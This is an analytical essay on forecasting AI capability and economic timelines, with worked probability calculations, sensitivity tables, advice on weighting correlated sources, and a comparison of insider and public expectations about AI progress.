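When no measurement can settle a forecast, a panel can vote on the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). For AGI, the panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that it exists. This guarantees an answer, but it means they are predicting the panel's opinion rather than whether AGI exists. In the survey's first report, the institute had to correct its account of a similar question, because a forecast of how many panelists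 will choose a description isn't the probability that the description is true.

### The 18-point example

Epoch AI puts the pace of frontier models at about 15 points a year since April 2024. METR's estimates of the acceleration, 1.4 and 1.9, would raise that to 21 and 28.5. At 15 points a year, a public model reaches the threshold in

18 ÷ 15 × 12 = 14.4 months.

The table assumes that private models are four months ahead of public ones, slightly less than the earlier estimate of about five months on average. The last column adds 21 months to the public date, 18 for adoption and three for the statistics to appear.

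| Points per year | Weight | Public model | Private model | Economic effect reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 14 months | 10 months | 35 months |
| 21 | 30% | 10 months | 6 months | 31 months |
| 28.5 | 20% | 8 months | 4 months | 29 months |

The weights are guesses. The slowest pace gets half the weight because public scores showed no acceleration up to June. The record rose 7.4 points in the 180 days between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, or 15 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is another reason for caution. It found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived, but that the data didn't establish a precise growth rate. Those three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, so an 18-point gain on the index may not bring an equal gain in other work.

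To turn the dates into probabilities, suppose that the true date differs from the calculated one with a standard deviation of three months. This allows for errors in the scores and for models arriving in steps. The end of 2027 is about 13 months away, so the chance that a public model reaches the threshold by then is 32% at the slowest pace, 82% at the middle one and 96% at the fastest. The overall forecast is

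0.5 × 32% + 0.3 × 82% + 0.2 × 96% = 60%.

The same calculation gives 90% for a private model.

The economic forecast needs a range of adoption delays. If the delay after release has a 25% chance of being six months, a 50% chance of being 18 months and a 25% chance of being four years, any effect has a 67% chance of appearing in the statistics by the end of 2029. But the effect may be too small to raise productivity growth to 4%, from about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. If it has a 40% chance of being large enough, the probability of 4% growth is 0.67 × 0.40 = 27%, plus a little for the chance that growth reaches 4% for reasons unrelated to AI.

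The answer to "Will AI be much better soon?" is therefore 90%, 60% or 27%. The next table shows how many months each date moves when one input changes.

| Input | Range | Private model | Public model | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | 15 to 28.5 points a year | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Private lead | 2.5 to 12 months | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold, at 21 points a year | 15 to 21 points away | 3 | 3 | 3 |
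| Adoption delay | 6 to 48 months | 0 | 0 | 42 |

The economic forecast depends far more on the adoption delay than on anything else. Evidence on how fast businesses adopt new models could move the forecast by years, while better information about private models would hardly improve it. For the private date, the lead has the widest range, but only because a one-year lead is possible. The two more likely leads, 2.5 and six months, give dates 3.5 months apart, which is half the difference that the pace makes.

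Assuming a fixed lead of four months also leaves out the chance that a private model has already passed the threshold. A one-year lead, which had a 15% weight in the earlier estimate, would put a private model 21 points ahead at the middle pace and 28.5 at the fastest, enough to pass the threshold in both cases. Those two paces have a combined weight of 50%, so the chance is 0.15 × 0.5, or about 8%.

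### Counting one origin once

Two of the three paces in the example rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic. AP (2026) reported the assessment in a story that also ran on a San Diego television station's website, and Bot Mutiny, EconoTimes, Lorica and Brinsa published their own accounts. None of them measured Anthropic's progress, so their articles add almost nothing to the evidence for METR's figure. METR chose its own methods but relied largely on Anthropic's data.

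A forecaster should trace each claim to the person or organisation that first measured or witnessed what it describes, and give the weight to that source. They should give an article separate weight only for what its reporter found independently.

Skipping this step can easily distort an average. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Averaging five articles that report METR's figure of 2 with Greenblatt's figure of roughly 1.2 gives 1.9, while averaging the two original figures gives 1.6. Greenblatt's figure probably deserves less than half the weight because it was a forecast made without METR's data, not because more articles report METR's figure.

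Some sources share only part of their evidence. A rule of thumb from survey statistics converts n related sources into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between their errors. Take a company's claim and ten articles about it, so that n is 11. If r is 0.9, they are worth 11 ÷ 10 = 1.1 independent sources. If each reporter did some separate checking and r is 0.3, they are worth 2.75. If one source would double the odds that the claim is true, 1.1 sources multiply them by only 2.1.

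When two analyses reach different conclusions, it can be hard to notice that they rely on the same data. In a post on recent AI progress, Todd contrasted outside analysts' view that Mythos was on trend with Anthropic's own index, on which it looked like about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A commenter pointed out that both used the same data from Anthropic. They differed only in how they read one set of scores, so the disagreement couldn't show whether the scores were right.

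Other analyses depend on those scores. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* took its values from a chart that Anthropic published without the underlying numbers. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* read the same kind of chart by eye and put Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161. If Anthropic scored Mythos two points too high, both analyses would repeat the error. METR's test of how long a task Mythos could complete is a better check because METR, not Anthropic, ran it.

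### Insiders and outsiders

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the responding staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, surveyed in August.

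The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives far later median dates for AGI, 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, but it uses a much more demanding definition. A system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. It must also be commercially available, so a private model can't qualify however good it is. Someone could consistently expect AI to make a great discovery in 2028 and AGI to arrive in 2050, because a discovery requires only one success in one field.

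The figures also measure different things. The 91% is a share of people, so it would be the same whether each of them was 60% or 99% confident. The panel's dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

It is also unclear who would settle the Nobel-level question. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three months after the survey, and people could argue about whether it counts under the question's wording, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and Alpöge steered the work.

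Anthropic's staff have better information than outsiders because many of them use models that aren't public, and they see experimental results early. But people who expect AI to advance quickly are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and those who own shares have a financial interest in the answer. Anthropic could separate these influences by surveying people when they are hired and again a year later. If 85% of new staff already expected a Nobel-level discovery, inside information would explain little of the 91%.

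The economic answers deserve more doubt. When the researchers put each group's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median growth of US GDP in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff, according to the Korean summary. The US economy last grew by about 17% in a year during the Second World War. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap. Among staff, 59% said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. People in METR's trial misjudged how much time AI saved them. The GDP forecasts can at least be scored in early 2031, when the first figures for 2030 come out.

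In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups therefore disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do, rather than what would follow. Conditional questions can separate these two sources of disagreement. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters, who predicted how much progress would speed up if AI reached certain hypothetical results.

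Few forecasts by either group have been scored, and hardly any on the same question. The record so far suggests that outsiders underestimate progress on tests:

- Domain experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to scores as high as AI reached on three benchmarks by June 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), and superforecasters did worse. If experts were as likely to guess too high as too low, and the errors were independent, all three would fall on the same low side one time in eight. The errors probably weren't independent, so this is weak evidence.
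- Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records a bet between two AI safety researchers. Paul Christiano gave less than 8% to an AI capable of gold by the end of 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky more than 16%. If the results of July 2025 count, Christiano's Brier score was at least 0.85 and Yudkowsky's was at most 0.71. Yudkowsky therefore did better, though a forecast close to 16% would still score badly.
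- In April and May 2026, the Institute's experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

The last case shows how a private model can spoil a public forecast. The survey gave 1.5 hours as the current record, but since February Anthropic's staff had been using a model that could do twice as much.

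Insiders have made the opposite mistake. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The reported share was just over 80% in May 2026, even at Anthropic. It seems reasonable to give insiders' statements extra weight on whether a model exists and what it can do, but little or no extra weight on how fast the rest of the economy will change.

### What would count against a large hidden lead

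People who believe in powerful hidden models can explain away a lack of evidence by saying that the models are hidden. If no observation could change their minds, the claim would be useless for forecasting. A lead of a particular size does have consequences, though, and a forecaster can write down in advance which observations should lower the estimate:

- **A small step after a long pause.** If Anthropic stops general releases for six months while its models improve by 15 points a year, it should have about 7.5 points of unreleased progress at the end. A new model only two or three points better than the old one would suggest that there was less to hold back.
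- **Dated internal scores.** A later assessment might show that the best model staff had in December 2026 was within a few points of the public ones.
- **Public models that catch up with better prompting.** If outsiders soon reproduce a private model's results with a model on sale, as Huang and Yang did with the 2025 Olympiad problems, the lead was partly a matter of effort.
- **Quick matches by rivals.** A competitor's public model might equal the restricted one within weeks on the same tests.
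- **Missing side effects.** Epoch AI found a spike in disclosed software flaws after Mythos. If a developer says that partners are using a far better model to find flaws and no new spike follows within several months, the claim becomes less likely.

Public scores can't rule out a constant private lead of 12 points on Epoch AI's index, even though the largest step between one public record and the next was 3.2 points from January 2025 to June 2026. If every developer released every model exactly ten months late, the public steps would be the same size as the private ones and would only arrive later. Small steps are evidence against a lead that built up and was then released all at once, but a pause or a dated internal score would be much more informative about a constant lead.

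Suppose a forecaster gives a one-year lead a 15% chance. The first new model after a long pause beats the old record by less than four points in 30% of cases if the lead is that large, since the developer might release a weaker version, and in 80% of cases if it is smaller. These rates are invented. A small step would then lower the 15% to

(0.15 × 0.30) ÷ (0.15 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.80) = 6%,

and a larger step would raise it to 38%. A believer who would raise the estimate after a big step has to lower it after a small one. The same applies to a sceptic, who should decide beforehand how large a step would be too big to dismiss.
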